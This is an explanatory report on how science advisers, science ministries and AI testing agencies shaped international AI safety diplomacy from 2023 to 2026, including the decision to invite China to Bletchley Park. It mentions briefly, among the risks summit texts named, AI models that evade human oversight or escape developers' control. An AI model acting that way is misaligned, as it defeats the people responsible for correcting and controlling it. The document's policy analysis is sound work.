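# Science Advisers and Science Agencies in International AI Safety Diplomacy

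## Who science advisers and science agencies are, and what they do in diplomacy

Since 2023 governments have met regularly to discuss the dangers of advanced AI, such as the risk that it could help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid, or that its developers could lose control of it. Diplomats run most international negotiations, but on AI, people who work in science do a good part of the work. They advise presidents and prime ministers, run research ministries, or test frontier models, which are among the most generally capable AI models at a given time. Some take part in the negotiations themselves. Others supply the findings that negotiators argue over, or keep in touch with colleagues in a rival country.

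A science adviser is an official who advises a head of government or ministers on science. A science agency is a public body that funds, measures or tests science and technology. The term also covers science ministries. The United States appointed its first science adviser during the Second World War and Britain formalised the post in 1963, according to the Royal Society's *Science diplomacy in an era of disruption* (2025). Australia, Canada, India and several other countries have created such posts more recently.

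### Four kinds of actor

The personal adviser works for one leader. In the United States this is usually the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress created in 1976. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 6612. Director; Associate Directors* and the section after it, the president appoints the director with the Senate's consent, and the director advises on the scientific aspects of national security, foreign relations and many other areas. Some presidents have also made the director Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, a title that needs no Senate vote and lets the adviser counsel the president in confidence. Michael Kratsios, whom the Senate confirmed in March 2025, holds both titles, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a congressional hearing. His office has about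 $8 million a year and an estimated 33 full-time posts. It has no laboratory and no regulatory role. The director does have access to the president, but how much that access is worth depends on the president.

Britain's Government Chief Scientific Adviser has a weaker legal basis but more formal independence. In *Professor Dame Angela McLean takes up role of Government Chief Scientific Adviser*, the government defined the job as giving independent scientific advice to the prime minister and Cabinet. The official *Guidance for government Chief Scientific Advisers and their Officials* asks for advice that is "proactive and demand-led", so McLean can raise matters no minister has asked about. She reports to the prime minister and to the cabinet secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, but the Institute for Government, a London think tank, notes that no legislation sets out the scope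 of her role. Since 1999, India has had a Principal Scientific Adviser who advises the prime minister and cabinet.

A science adviser with access to a leader may still not be free to negotiate. In the funding act for fiscal year 2026, Congress barred OSTP from using its money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China" unless a later law authorises it (Congressional Record, 2026). OSTP may also go ahead with an activity if, after consulting the FBI, it certifies that the activity carries no risk of passing sensitive technology or data to China and will not knowingly involve officials whom the United States holds directly responsible for human rights violations. It must then send Congress the agenda, the main participants, the place and the timing at least 30 days ahead.

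This dispute is more than a decade old. The Department of Justice and OSTP argued that an earlier version of the restriction infringed the president's constitutional authority over diplomacy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The President's Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2012). The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, did not address the constitutional question but concluded that OSTP had broken the Antideficiency Act, which bars spending money that Congress has not provided. Congress then enacted similar limits for the next two fiscal years. The wording covers bilateral dealings, so it appears not to cover a summit or United Nations meeting attended by Chinese delegates. But an official whose statutory job includes advising the president on science in foreign relations needs a certificate before using the office's budget for a bilateral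 meeting with a Chinese counterpart.

A science ministry has a budget, a large staff and a minister who speaks openly for the government. China's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) plans and funds research and handles much of the country's scientific cooperation with other states. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology did similar work from 2023 and housed the country's AI testing agency. In July 2026 the science brief moved to a newly merged department, as Times Higher Education's *McDonald seen as likely science minister amid reshuffle confusion* (2026) reported. That department is now called the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The new science minister's responsibilities, which the government lists under *Chris McDonald MP* (2025), include quantum technology and engineering biology but not AI.

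The testing agency is the newest of the four. It runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The British one is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. China has presented a network of institutions, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), as its counterpart.

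CAISI knows more about testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 analysis of US-China talks on AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have all agreed to let it evaluate advanced models. Those agreements are voluntary, and CAISI can make recommendations but cannot license a model or stop its release. The Asia Society uses the term "expertise-authority gap" for this mismatch between bodies that can test AI models and bodies that have the power to decide or negotiate. CAISI is also small. For fiscal year 2027 the Trump administration asked Congress for an extra $16 million, which would bring CAISI's whole budget to $27 million, even as it proposed cutting the budget of NIST, its parent agency, by more than half.

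National academies are the furthest removed from government. The Royal Society and the US National Academy of Sciences are self-governing bodies of eminent scientists. They can publish advice and convene meetings without a minister's approval, but they cannot commit a government to anything. Academies differ between countries, though, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences is a state institution.

People move between these roles, sometimes within a week. Patrick Vallance was Britain's chief scientific adviser during the Covid pandemic and later its science minister. He left the ministry on 20 July 2026 (Times Higher Education, *Patrick Vallance quits as science minister*, 2026). Four days later the government named him chair of a new AI Taskforce for the prime minister (Cabinet Office, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, 2026). In September Jade Leung became both vice-chair of UK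 AISI and security adviser to that taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). A foreign counterpart who meets either of them has to work out which role they are speaking in.

### Three forms of science diplomacy

The Royal Society's *New frontiers in science diplomacy* (2010) set out the usual way of classifying this work. It drew on a meeting that the society held with the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) in London in June 2009.

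"Science in diplomacy" means informing foreign policy with scientific advice. A well-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists review existing research and include differing views, rather than doing original research for the panel. The closest equivalent in AI is the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on what AI systems can do and what risks they carry. Its advisory panel is made up of nominees from about thirty countries.

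In "diplomacy for science", governments make it easier for scientists to work together. They pool money for a machine that no single country would pay for, such as the Large Hadron Collider, or they settle visa and intellectual property issues. Diplomats helped engineers work together in this way in May 2024, when ten countries and the European Union agreed in Seoul to link their AI safety institutes.

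The third form, "science for diplomacy", uses scientific cooperation to improve relations between countries. CERN, the European physics laboratory, enabled some of the first post-war contacts between German and Israeli scientists. In 2004, after Libya gave up its weapons programmes, its first bilateral treaty with the United States was a scientific agreement. For AI, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought senior Chinese and Western researchers together since October 2023, while their governments compete over the same technology.

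Those dialogues also count as science in diplomacy, because the participants issue statements for governments to act on. In their 2025 revision, the Royal Society and AAAS acknowledged that the scheme's three similar names were easy to mix up and that some activities fitted more than one category. They reduced the scheme to two dimensions, "science impacting diplomacy" and "diplomacy impacting science".

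The change in outlook matters more than the new labels. In 2010 the Royal Society said that scientific values "are the same the world over". By 2025 it warned that leading scientific nations may not share the same research values, and that science can itself cause rivalry. Its example was the growing competition between the United States and China, driven partly by rivalry over technologies such as AI and semiconductors. The two governments had recently renewed their science and technology agreement but excluded those technologies. The revision also covers sanctions and research restrictions. The three forms of science diplomacy from 2010 all assume that the aim is more contact, so a law like the one limiting OSTP's dealings with China fits none of them.

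The new two-part framework is probably no clearer than the old three-part one. The Royal Society puts what used to be called science for diplomacy under "science impacting diplomacy", but it discusses unofficial dialogues, once a leading example of science for diplomacy, under the other heading. Robinson, Adamson and colleagues (2025), in *Can science diplomacy keep up with a world in crisis?*, object that the new framework oversimplifies the realities of power, politics and expertise. For AI, the three older categories still distinguish activities better. The revision does add a reminder that governments can use science diplomacy to compete as well as to cooperate.

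### Who is in the room

Diplomats also classify talks by who attends. In Track 1 talks, officials meet officials, as Americans and Chinese did to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Track 2 talks involve only private experts, such as academics, company researchers and retired officials. Track 1.5 talks include both serving officials and private experts, and the officials often attend in a personal capacity so that nothing they say binds their government. Usage is loose. For example, the Royal Society's 2025 description of "track-two" dialogues includes politicians and diplomats, which makes them Track 1.5 by the stricter definition.

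Under the strict definition, a Track 2 meeting becomes Track 1.5 if a CAISI scientist or an OSTP official joins, and it then needs whatever permissions Track 1.5 requires. Academy fellows can attend without those permissions, which is why academies matter most when official relations are bad. During the 1980s, the US and Soviet academies ran parallel committees on arms control, and the Royal Society's 2010 report repeats the view that their conversations laid the groundwork for dialogue between Presidents Reagan and Gorbachev.

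Unofficial talks are of little use if nobody in power hears about them. According to the same report, the outsiders must be credible and influential, and officials must recognise what the outsiders are doing. At the Cold War meetings between academies, both sides openly accepted that participants would report back to their political leaders.

### What they contribute, and for whom they speak

The most straightforward thing science advisers do is advise their own governments before international meetings. Arati Prabhakar, who directed OSTP under President Biden, said in a 2023 Fortune interview, *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks*, that she had discussed AI with the president several times. She compared the state of the field with medicine before clinical trials. Nobody can predict exactly how a drug will act in one patient, she said, but trials make it possible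 to know enough.

Science advisers and science agency officials also serve as delegates. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, to the first AI safety summit in 2023. Kratsios attended the UN Security Council's meeting on AI and international security on 23 September 2026 (Donovan, *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*, 2026).

Testing agencies in particular provide measurements, which any serious agreement would probably need. If two governments promise to hold back any model that gives real help with a biological weapon, the promise means little until both can test for "real help" and get roughly the same answer. Negotiators need a shared account of the evidence even earlier, because they will not get as far as setting thresholds if they disagree about whether a danger exists. A shared vocabulary can also help. The US National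 Academy of Sciences and a Chinese group of arms control scientists once compiled a Chinese-English glossary of nuclear security terms because ambiguous words were getting in the way of talks.

Science advisers and agencies also keep in contact with their foreign counterparts. Britain's Science and Innovation Network had around ninety staff in forty cities by 2010, most of them in embassies and consulates. The first agreement the United States signed with the People's Republic of China after recognising it in 1979 was about science and technology. Officials rarely settle anything through such contact, but they learn whom to call.

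All of this depends on advisers' reputation for telling the truth about evidence, but they also speak for a government. John Beddington, then Britain's chief scientific adviser, warned at the 2009 meeting that scientists who join "the diplomatic game" may find others using science for political ends. The Royal Society now tells advisers not to advocate openly for a particular diplomatic outcome, and to make clear which role they are playing. This is sound advice for an academy fellow, but an OSTP director who leads a delegation would find it nearly impossible to follow, because a delegate's job is to argue for an outcome.

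Testing agencies have the same problem, though it is less visible. CAISI's budget request covers evaluations of American and foreign models, and it justifies the money partly by "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". This gives Chinese officials a reason to discount CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models, even if the tests are faultless. The Asia Society notes that administration officials reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to pause publication of its evaluations. Yet closeness to government also makes science advisers and agency staff worth sending, because a foreign ministry is free to ignore an academy that speaks independently about the evidence.

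### AI summits and main US-China meetings, 2023–2026

| Date | Series | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI summit | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, United Kingdom |
| 15 November 2023 | US-China | Presidents Biden and Xi agree in Woodside, California, to hold government talks on AI |
| 14 May 2024 | US-China | First intergovernmental dialogue on AI, Geneva |
| 21–22 May 2024 | AI summit | AI Seoul Summit, South Korea |
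| 16 November 2024 | US-China | Biden and Xi affirm in Lima that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| 10–11 February 2025 | AI summit | AI Action Summit, Paris |
| February 2026 | AI summit | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi |
| May 2026 | US-China | Presidents Trump and Xi meet in Beijing; China announces a new government dialogue on AI |
| September 2026 | US-China | Agreement on the "Super Intelligence" Dialogue (SI Dialogue), named after the Trump administration's term for AI |

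## Whether to invite China: the first safety summit at Bletchley Park

Britain announced in June 2023 that it would host the first international summit on AI safety. The government planned to build on discussions at the G7 and the OECD, neither of which includes China, and at first spoke of inviting "like-minded" countries. Over the summer, ministers decided to invite China, against the wishes of some allies and part of their own party. In November, China's vice minister of science and technology shared a stage with the US commerce secretary at Bletchley Park.

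### From "like-minded" countries to an invitation

On 4 July 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, told a committee of senior MPs that the summit would bring together like-minded nations. He said an AI alliance that included countries such as China and Russia was still "a long way" off (LBC, *World 'a long way' from alliance on AI, Sunak says*, 2023).

People outside the government soon pressed him to go further. Patrick Vallance, who had recently stepped down as chief scientific adviser, did so in mid-July. Tobias Ellwood, who chaired the Commons defence committee, compared AI with nuclear power and wanted every major country involved from the start. Darren Jones, a Labour committee chair, wrote that China "ought to be" there but accepted that tension with the United States would keep military AI off the agenda, as UKTN's *China should be at UK’s AI summit, says Labour’s Darren Jones* (2023)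 reported.

Air Street Press, the publishing arm of a London venture capital firm that invests in AI, noted reports that the European Union, the United States and Japan had all objected to inviting China. *UK and Japan spar over inviting China to global AI summit* (2023), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, presented the dispute as evidence of division within the G7.

James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, confirmed the invitation on 19 September. He argued that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading nations in the technology (VOA, *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*). Jeremy Hunt, the chancellor, said that month that China would not be invited "to every single part of the summit" (Politico, *U.K. Chancellor Jeremy Hunt defends China’s invitation to AI summit*). Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told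 the Financial Times that the government was still "working through" how China would take part.

The invitation came at an awkward time for Sunak, who was facing a backlash from Conservative MPs over his China policy. The public had also just learned that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher in March on suspicion of spying for Beijing. In October the technology minister Paul Scully gave Parliament the official justification. Parallel Parliament's *China* (2023) reproduces his statement, which said that British policy was to protect the country's institutions, align with partners and engage with China where that served the national interest, and that ministers had "determined that it is in our national interest to invite China".

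For a while it was unclear whether China would come. On 17 October the United States tightened its controls on exports of advanced AI chips. The next day President Xi Jinping introduced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposed "unilateral coercive measures". Dowden announced on 26 October that China had accepted, but two days before the summit Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) judged that Beijing was leaving itself room to withdraw.

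Sunak defended the invitation in a speech at the Royal Society on the day of Dowden's announcement. He said there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers, as quoted in *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* (2023). He added that inviting China might not have been easy but was the right thing to do.

### What the two chief scientific advisers said

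Vallance made his case at a Tony Blair Institute conference, as reported in The National's *Rishi Sunak urged to invite China to global AI regulation summit* (2023). "It's never sensible to exclude the people who are leading in certain areas," he said. He added that China was doing important work on AI and raising legitimate questions about how to respond to it. He also described AI as a potentially "autonomous" threat that should concern every country, and admitted that nobody knew where it would lead.

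Vallance was speaking as a private citizen when he gave evidence on 3 May. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Sir Patrick Vallance—Valedictory* (2023) already listed him as the former adviser, so his remarks were not official scientific advice. No public evidence shows that they influenced Sunak. Two months later, Cleverly used similar language about excluding leaders in the field, but many others had made the argument by then. Vallance mostly wanted Chinese expertise included, whereas ministers emphasised keeping the British public safe.

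Angela McLean, his successor, appears to have taken no public position on the invitation. She came closest on 28 November, after the summit, in evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, published as *Large language models* (2023). "We cannot do this on our own," she said of regulating AI, and she called the Chinese attitude towards regulation "quite interesting to read about".

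McLean's office wrote an appendix to the government's discussion paper on the risks of frontier AI. She called the main paper "a sort of call to arms" and the appendix "honest brokerage", because the appendix set out what researchers on different sides believed. After the summit she agreed to represent Britain on the advisory board of a new international scientific report, and encouraged chief scientific advisers in other countries to join it. She knew her counterparts from Australia, Canada, the United States and New Zealand best, and they were "in a sort of club together" with her. That network is useful for recruiting experts, but it does not include China.

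Contact with Chinese officials went through Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit. Clifford was a technology investor who also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder. He told MPs that he had worked a lot with the Chinese government while preparing the summit, and had taken part in some unofficial "track 2" talks over the summer.

### Which sessions China joined

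On 8 November, Clifford gave the clearest account of the two-day summit in oral evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, published as *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He said Britain ran two meetings in parallel on the second day.

| Session | Governments taking part | Was China there? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November: opening plenary and roundtables | All attending countries, with companies and civil society | Yes | Bletchley Declaration |
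| 2 November: ministerial track, chaired by the science secretary | Open to ministers from all 28 countries | Yes | Support for a "State of the Science" report |
| 2 November: safety testing session, chaired by the prime minister | Ten countries and the European Union, with AI companies | No | Joint statement on testing frontier models |

This understandably confused reporters at the time. The vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, did not appear in the second day's handshakes or group photograph, and British officials declined to say why China was missing. His ministry then announced that he had been present. In *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*, Reuters took this to mean that he had joined Sunak's session. Clifford's account, that Wu was in the other meeting, fits the evidence better. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the official statement from Sunak's session, does not list China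 among the participants.

China therefore endorsed the declaration and the plan for a scientific report. It did not join the testing statement, in which governments said they would build their own capacity to test frontier models, work towards shared methods and share results where it was safe. Clifford said nine companies had agreed to cooperate with testing before release. Their commitment was also voluntary, and he conceded that a company could in theory withdraw "tomorrow".

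It was unclear whether China had refused to sign the testing statement or Britain had never asked it to. Reuters raised the first possibility, and the Chinese ministry would not explain. Clifford said there had been no disagreement, because the organisers had always planned to hold a session for like-minded countries only. That may overstate how early they decided, since Dowden was still working out the terms in September. But Dowden told Bloomberg on the summit's first day that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions, so the exclusion was not a response to anything Wu did on the second day.

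Clifford gave two reasons for it. The first was trust, because the testing would be intrusive and the governments involved had long cooperated on security. The second was commercial. Chinese AI companies did not serve customers abroad, and Western ones did not serve customers in China, so the two groups were "in two separate universes".

The commercial reason was the weaker one. Aaron Bell, an MP on the committee, pointed out that the separation might not last. It was already incomplete in 2023, because people in any country can run a model once its developer publishes its full workings. Clifford himself listed open release among the hardest questions the summit left unresolved, and Wu had defended it in his speech at the opening session.

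The trust argument is stronger, and it explains how the summit was organized. Britain dealt with China mainly through science ministries, on shared evidence, and kept security testing for a meeting of leaders and close partners. That let Sunak include China without asking the United States to discuss its companies' most sensitive models in front of a Chinese official. It also meant that China was absent from the one discussion about how governments would check models.

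### The argument over including a rival

Supporters of inviting China mostly started from the point that AI risks cross borders. If a model built in one country helps someone design a pathogen, other countries' rules will not contain the outbreak. Jonathan Berry, Viscount Camrose, then the minister for AI, argued in City A.M.'s *UK minister* that the world could not have one method of ensuring safety for China and another for everyone else, because that "would not be safe."

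Berry did not explain why, but he probably meant that the laxer of the two systems would set the level of risk for everybody. Yet separate systems are not dangerous merely because they are separate. Clifford told MPs that China's existing rules for AI companies were much more stringent than anything in the West, partly because a state without free speech has to restrict its models tightly. Air Street Press saw that as the problem. It cited Chinese rules requiring AI output to reflect "Socialist Core Values" and argued that they served political control more than safety. A model could satisfy censors without anyone having checked whether it would help to plan a biological attack. Berry's argument depends on whether both systems look for the same catastrophic capabilities, and a summit can at least establish which capabilities those are.

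The second argument for inclusion concerned timing. *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, by Garfinkel and Heim, describes the discussion at a private expert workshop that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, held before the summit. Several participants thought the summit might be the only chance to bring China into productive talks, because the G7 and OECD would leave it out by default and the United Nations might move too slowly. China would be more willing to adopt a framework it had helped to write, and its own policy was still flexible enough to influence. Export controls on chips would probably only delay its ability to build dangerous models.

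At least one participant disagreed. Chinese delegates might put off other guests and increase discord, and some subjects would be harder to discuss freely in front of them. Garfinkel and Heim suggested that side meetings could reduce these problems, which is roughly the solution Britain chose. When reports of partial exclusion appeared, Global Times quoted a Chinese security scholar who accused the "like-minded" countries of forming a "small circle". The complaint was predictable, since Britain had asked China to help write the rules and then held the most important session without it.

 

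Liz Truss, Sunak's immediate predecessor as prime minister, wrote to him the week before the summit that she was "deeply disturbed" by the invitation, City A.M.'s *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules* reported. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and a tool for national security, and that no reasonable person would expect it to keep to what the summit agreed. She reminded Sunak that Dowden himself had ordered the removal of Huawei equipment from Britain's 5G networks in 2020.

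Berry replied that the summit concerned only safety and that Britain would share advances in the technology only with its allies. That answers the Huawei comparison fairly well, since discussing risks does not put Chinese equipment in British networks. It does not answer Truss's doubt that China would keep its word. Horsfall, in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat*, supported the invitation but accepted that Truss "may well" be right about this. A better reply is that the summit was never going to produce enforceable promises, though that also makes China's signature less valuable.

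Air Street Press went further than Truss and argued that China would try to reshape any institution it joined. Its examples included China's unmet commitments at the World Trade Organization and its conduct at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms standards. It wrote that China had pressed company delegates there to vote its way and had promoted a new internet protocol that would let network operators read and block traffic. It also doubted that global governance was feasible. It argued that experts in democracies could not yet agree whether they were trying to prevent catastrophes, make AI fairer or widen access to it, so inviting "a motivated adversary with a clear philosophy" seemed reckless.

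These are serious examples, but they are only loosely comparable to Bletchley Park. The telecoms agency holds votes and sets standards that companies build to, while the summit did neither. Air Street Press also acknowledged that many of China's efforts at the agency had failed once democracies organised against them. Its warning would apply more strongly to a future body that writes binding standards for testing.

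In *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023), Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative cited the 1968 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit the spread of nuclear weapons as a precedent for cooperation between countries without good relations. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security was doubtful. American diplomats often complained to him that China put its wider contest with the United States ahead of shared problems such as climate change and space debris. He also thought that joining safety talks might just give Beijing time to develop its own AI. The two disagreed about whether China would treat AI safety as a separate problem, which a two-day meeting could not settle.

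### What the signatories agreed to

The full text is in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the declaration, so some accounts list 28 signatories and others 29. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

The signatories defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and some narrow systems that could cause comparable harm. They named deliberate misuse and loss of control as sources of substantial risk, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Clifford said the definition of frontier AI had been contentious before the negotiations began.

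They then agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to each develop policies based on those risks, cooperating "as appropriate". They also resolved to support an inclusive international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024. They agreed that developers of unusually powerful systems had a particularly strong responsibility to ensure those systems were safe, including by testing them.

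So China endorsed safety testing in principle but stayed out of an arrangement for governments to carry out tests with companies. The declaration sets no limit on any model, creates no inspector and requires no government to pass a law. Clifford told MPs that it was "not a treaty" and created no formal obligations. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) likewise calls it a political commitment.

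### What China's presence changed

The clearest effect of inviting China was that it signed the declaration, which became the first shared statement on frontier AI to carry both American and Chinese names. Without China, the United States, its allies and a number of other countries would have issued a statement that left out the second power in frontier AI. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, wrote in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (2023) that the British had not come close to solving every policy problem but had "engineered a major diplomatic breakthrough". China also backed the scientific report that later became the International AI Safety Report.

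Inviting China probably made the declaration less precise. Clifford said that the organisers "had to keep the declaration relatively high-level" while describing the differences with China. The text twice allows for "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". That wording would suit Beijing, but it would equally suit Britain and the United States, neither of which wanted to copy the European Union's AI law. Clifford declined to discuss who had asked for what. Nothing in the final text resembles the takeover that Air Street Press feared.

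It is harder to tell whether the summit changed Chinese policy. In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI’s Frontier*, Singer (2024) called the invitation "politically challenging but ultimately correct". Singer reported that Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had since called for measures to prevent humans losing control of AI. The Communist Party's Third Plenum, a 2024 meeting that set long-term economic and social policy, had called for AI safety oversight and linked it to national security. Chinese leaders had also repeatedly praised Bletchley's role in international governance.

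That sequence is consistent with the workshop's prediction that China would value a process it had helped to create, but it does not show that the summit caused the change. Prominent Chinese academics had already signed a public statement on extreme AI risks earlier in 2023. Andrew Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists, co-wrote a call for tighter regulation a week before the summit, and Xi's governance initiative also came out before it. Bletchley may have given Chinese officials a respectable international text to cite at home, but their interest was growing anyway.

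The effect on relations between China and the United States is also hard to trace. Presidents Biden and Xi met two weeks after the summit and agreed to government talks on AI, but their officials had already been working towards that meeting. Drexel warned at the time against reading the summit as a sign that the two countries were growing closer, since the United States had tightened its chip controls only weeks earlier.

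Truss had doubted that China would honour the summit's conclusions. The declaration contained so few firm commitments that her prediction is almost impossible to test. In 2025, Opinio Juris criticised Britain's own change of direction, saying that its policy on AI safety had taken "a sharp turn".

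## How science offices shaped the later summits, from Seoul to New Delhi

At Bletchley Park, Britain had kept two groups separate. A wide group, which included China, agreed on a declaration, and a narrow one discussed testing. South Korea kept this division in May 2024, but France in February 2025 and India in February 2026 each offered everybody a single text with little about safety.

### How a summit text is made

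A summit's host picks a theme, and officials draft a text around it. Delegations then negotiate the wording, and governments decide whether to endorse the result. India left the fullest public record of these steps.

Before delegations began to argue about a declaration, India divided the New Delhi summit's work into seven themes, which it called chakras, and set up a working group for each. Safety was one theme, under the title "safe and trusted AI". The others were economic growth, access to AI resources, science, skills, social inclusion, and energy-efficient AI. India chaired every group alongside co-chairs from other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*. The government's Press Information Bureau (2026) reported that more than 100 countries were taking part by early February.

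On 10 February, nine days before the date in the declaration, EU officials sent member states a draft already labelled "revised". The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) differs from the final text only in a few points of spelling and grammar, a blank for the number of countries, and the letters A, B and C in place of the signatories' names. Negotiation over the wording had therefore in effect finished before the leaders met, and governments only had to decide whether to sign.

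The New Delhi summit had a working group called "safe and trusted AI", but the matching part of the summit's declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". No public document shows who asked for the new word. The United States and Britain are plausible candidates, since both had removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025, but India may equally have made the change itself to avoid a quarrel.

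Science offices have the most influence at the start of the summit process, when working groups need experts, and at the end, if an adviser leads a delegation. They can easily be left out in between. For example, EU officials sent India's draft to a working party on telecommunications rather than one on research. At the signing stage, the director of OSTP led the American delegation in New Delhi, accompanied by under secretaries from the State and Commerce departments, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

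| Summit | Lead office | Who endorsed the main texts | Who stayed out | Safety in the texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea's presidential office and science ministry, with Britain | Leaders: ten countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | China | One of three priorities, plus a separate statement on safety science |
| Paris, February 2025 | French presidency, with India as co-chair | 61 signatories | United States, Britain | One item in a list of qualities that AI should have |
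| New Delhi, February 2026 | India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | 88 countries and organisations at first, 91 later | None of the leading AI powers | About 100 of nearly 900 words, on "security" |

### Seoul: a science ministry as host

President Yoon Suk Yeol and Rishi Sunak chaired an online session for leaders on 21 May 2024. The next day Lee Jong-ho, South Korea's minister of science and ICT, and Michelle Donelan, the British science secretary, chaired a meeting of ministers at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology, a government laboratory. The hosts had widened Bletchley's theme to "safety, innovation and inclusivity", and the leaders' declaration treated the three as connected goals.

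The hosts of the Seoul summit used several texts, so the wider theme did not reduce the safety content. The leaders' declaration came from the ten countries and the EU that had met without China for the testing session at Bletchley. They attached a statement of intent to link their safety institutes. A broader group signed the ministers' statement, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. They named specific dangers, such as a model that helps someone make a chemical or biological weapon or that evades human oversight. They also agreed to work on thresholds, the levels of risk at which a model would be too dangerous without further safeguards, and to have proposals ready for the French summit.

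Chinese officials attended the ministers' meeting, but China did not join the statement. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, went further and signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments with fifteen other developers. They promised to publish how they would measure severe risks, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep those risks below set limits. The companies would set these limits themselves, an obvious weakness, but negotiators still cited the commitments as groundwork in November 2026.

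South Korea's science ministry could also carry out what it had agreed to. That November, six months after the Seoul summit, the country opened its own AI safety institute inside a state-funded electronics and telecommunications research institute. A foreign or digital ministry with no laboratories would have found it harder to do this so quickly.

### Paris: a president's summit

France ran its summit from the presidency, under Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive and President Macron's envoy. The title changed from "Safety" to "Action", and the programme covered jobs, culture, AI for the public interest and global governance as well as trust. The main new funding went to public-interest AI. The BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* reported that several countries had announced a $400 million partnership for uses such as health care. China also presented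 CnAISDA to a foreign audience at the summit.

The delegations in Paris were more senior than those at Bletchley and less scientific. Vice President JD Vance led the American delegation and Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing led the Chinese one, which a vice minister of science had led in 2023. Shortly before the summit, Reuters reported that OSTP's second-ranking official would travel with Vance but that nobody from the US AI Safety Institute would. That left out the Americans who knew most about testing models. Governments had expected to discuss thresholds at the summit, but the final statement contained none.

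India, China, France, Germany and the African Union were among the 61 signatories, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*. The United States and Britain declined to sign, giving different reasons. Vance warned in his speech that "excessive regulation" could kill a transformative industry. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was closer to the British view and called the summit a missed opportunity.

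### India and its Principal Scientific Adviser

India's electronics ministry ran the New Delhi summit, and its minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the results. Ajay Sood, a physicist and the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, played a supporting role. He attended a closed meeting on "Science, Safety and Society" that the ministry had designated an official preparatory event, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative Hosts Pre-Summit Dialogue in New Delhi* (2025). He spoke to reporters at the summit, and his office published white papers before and after it.

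On its page *Artificial Intelligence*, the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser to the Government of India describes those papers as explanatory documents that readers should not take as "formal policy positions of the Office". This lets Sood suggest ideas that the government can disown, but it also makes it hard for a foreign delegation to know how much weight to give the papers.

The January 2026 paper comes closest to a position on governance. It proposes a "techno-legal" framework, which Sood said "embeds legal, technical, and institutional safeguards into AI systems by design". Compliance would be built into the software, and breaches would still be punished. A hospital's AI system might, for example, refuse to open a patient's record without a logged permission. According to IANS's *Centre releases white paper on strengthening AI governance*, the framework combines basic legal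 protections, rules for particular sectors and technical controls. *India's "Techno-Legal" AI Framework Aims to Balance Innovation and Safety* (2026) reports that it also relies on companies to regulate themselves through transparency reports, with incentives for good behaviour. The framework described there also provides for a safety institute to test systems and a national database of AI incidents.

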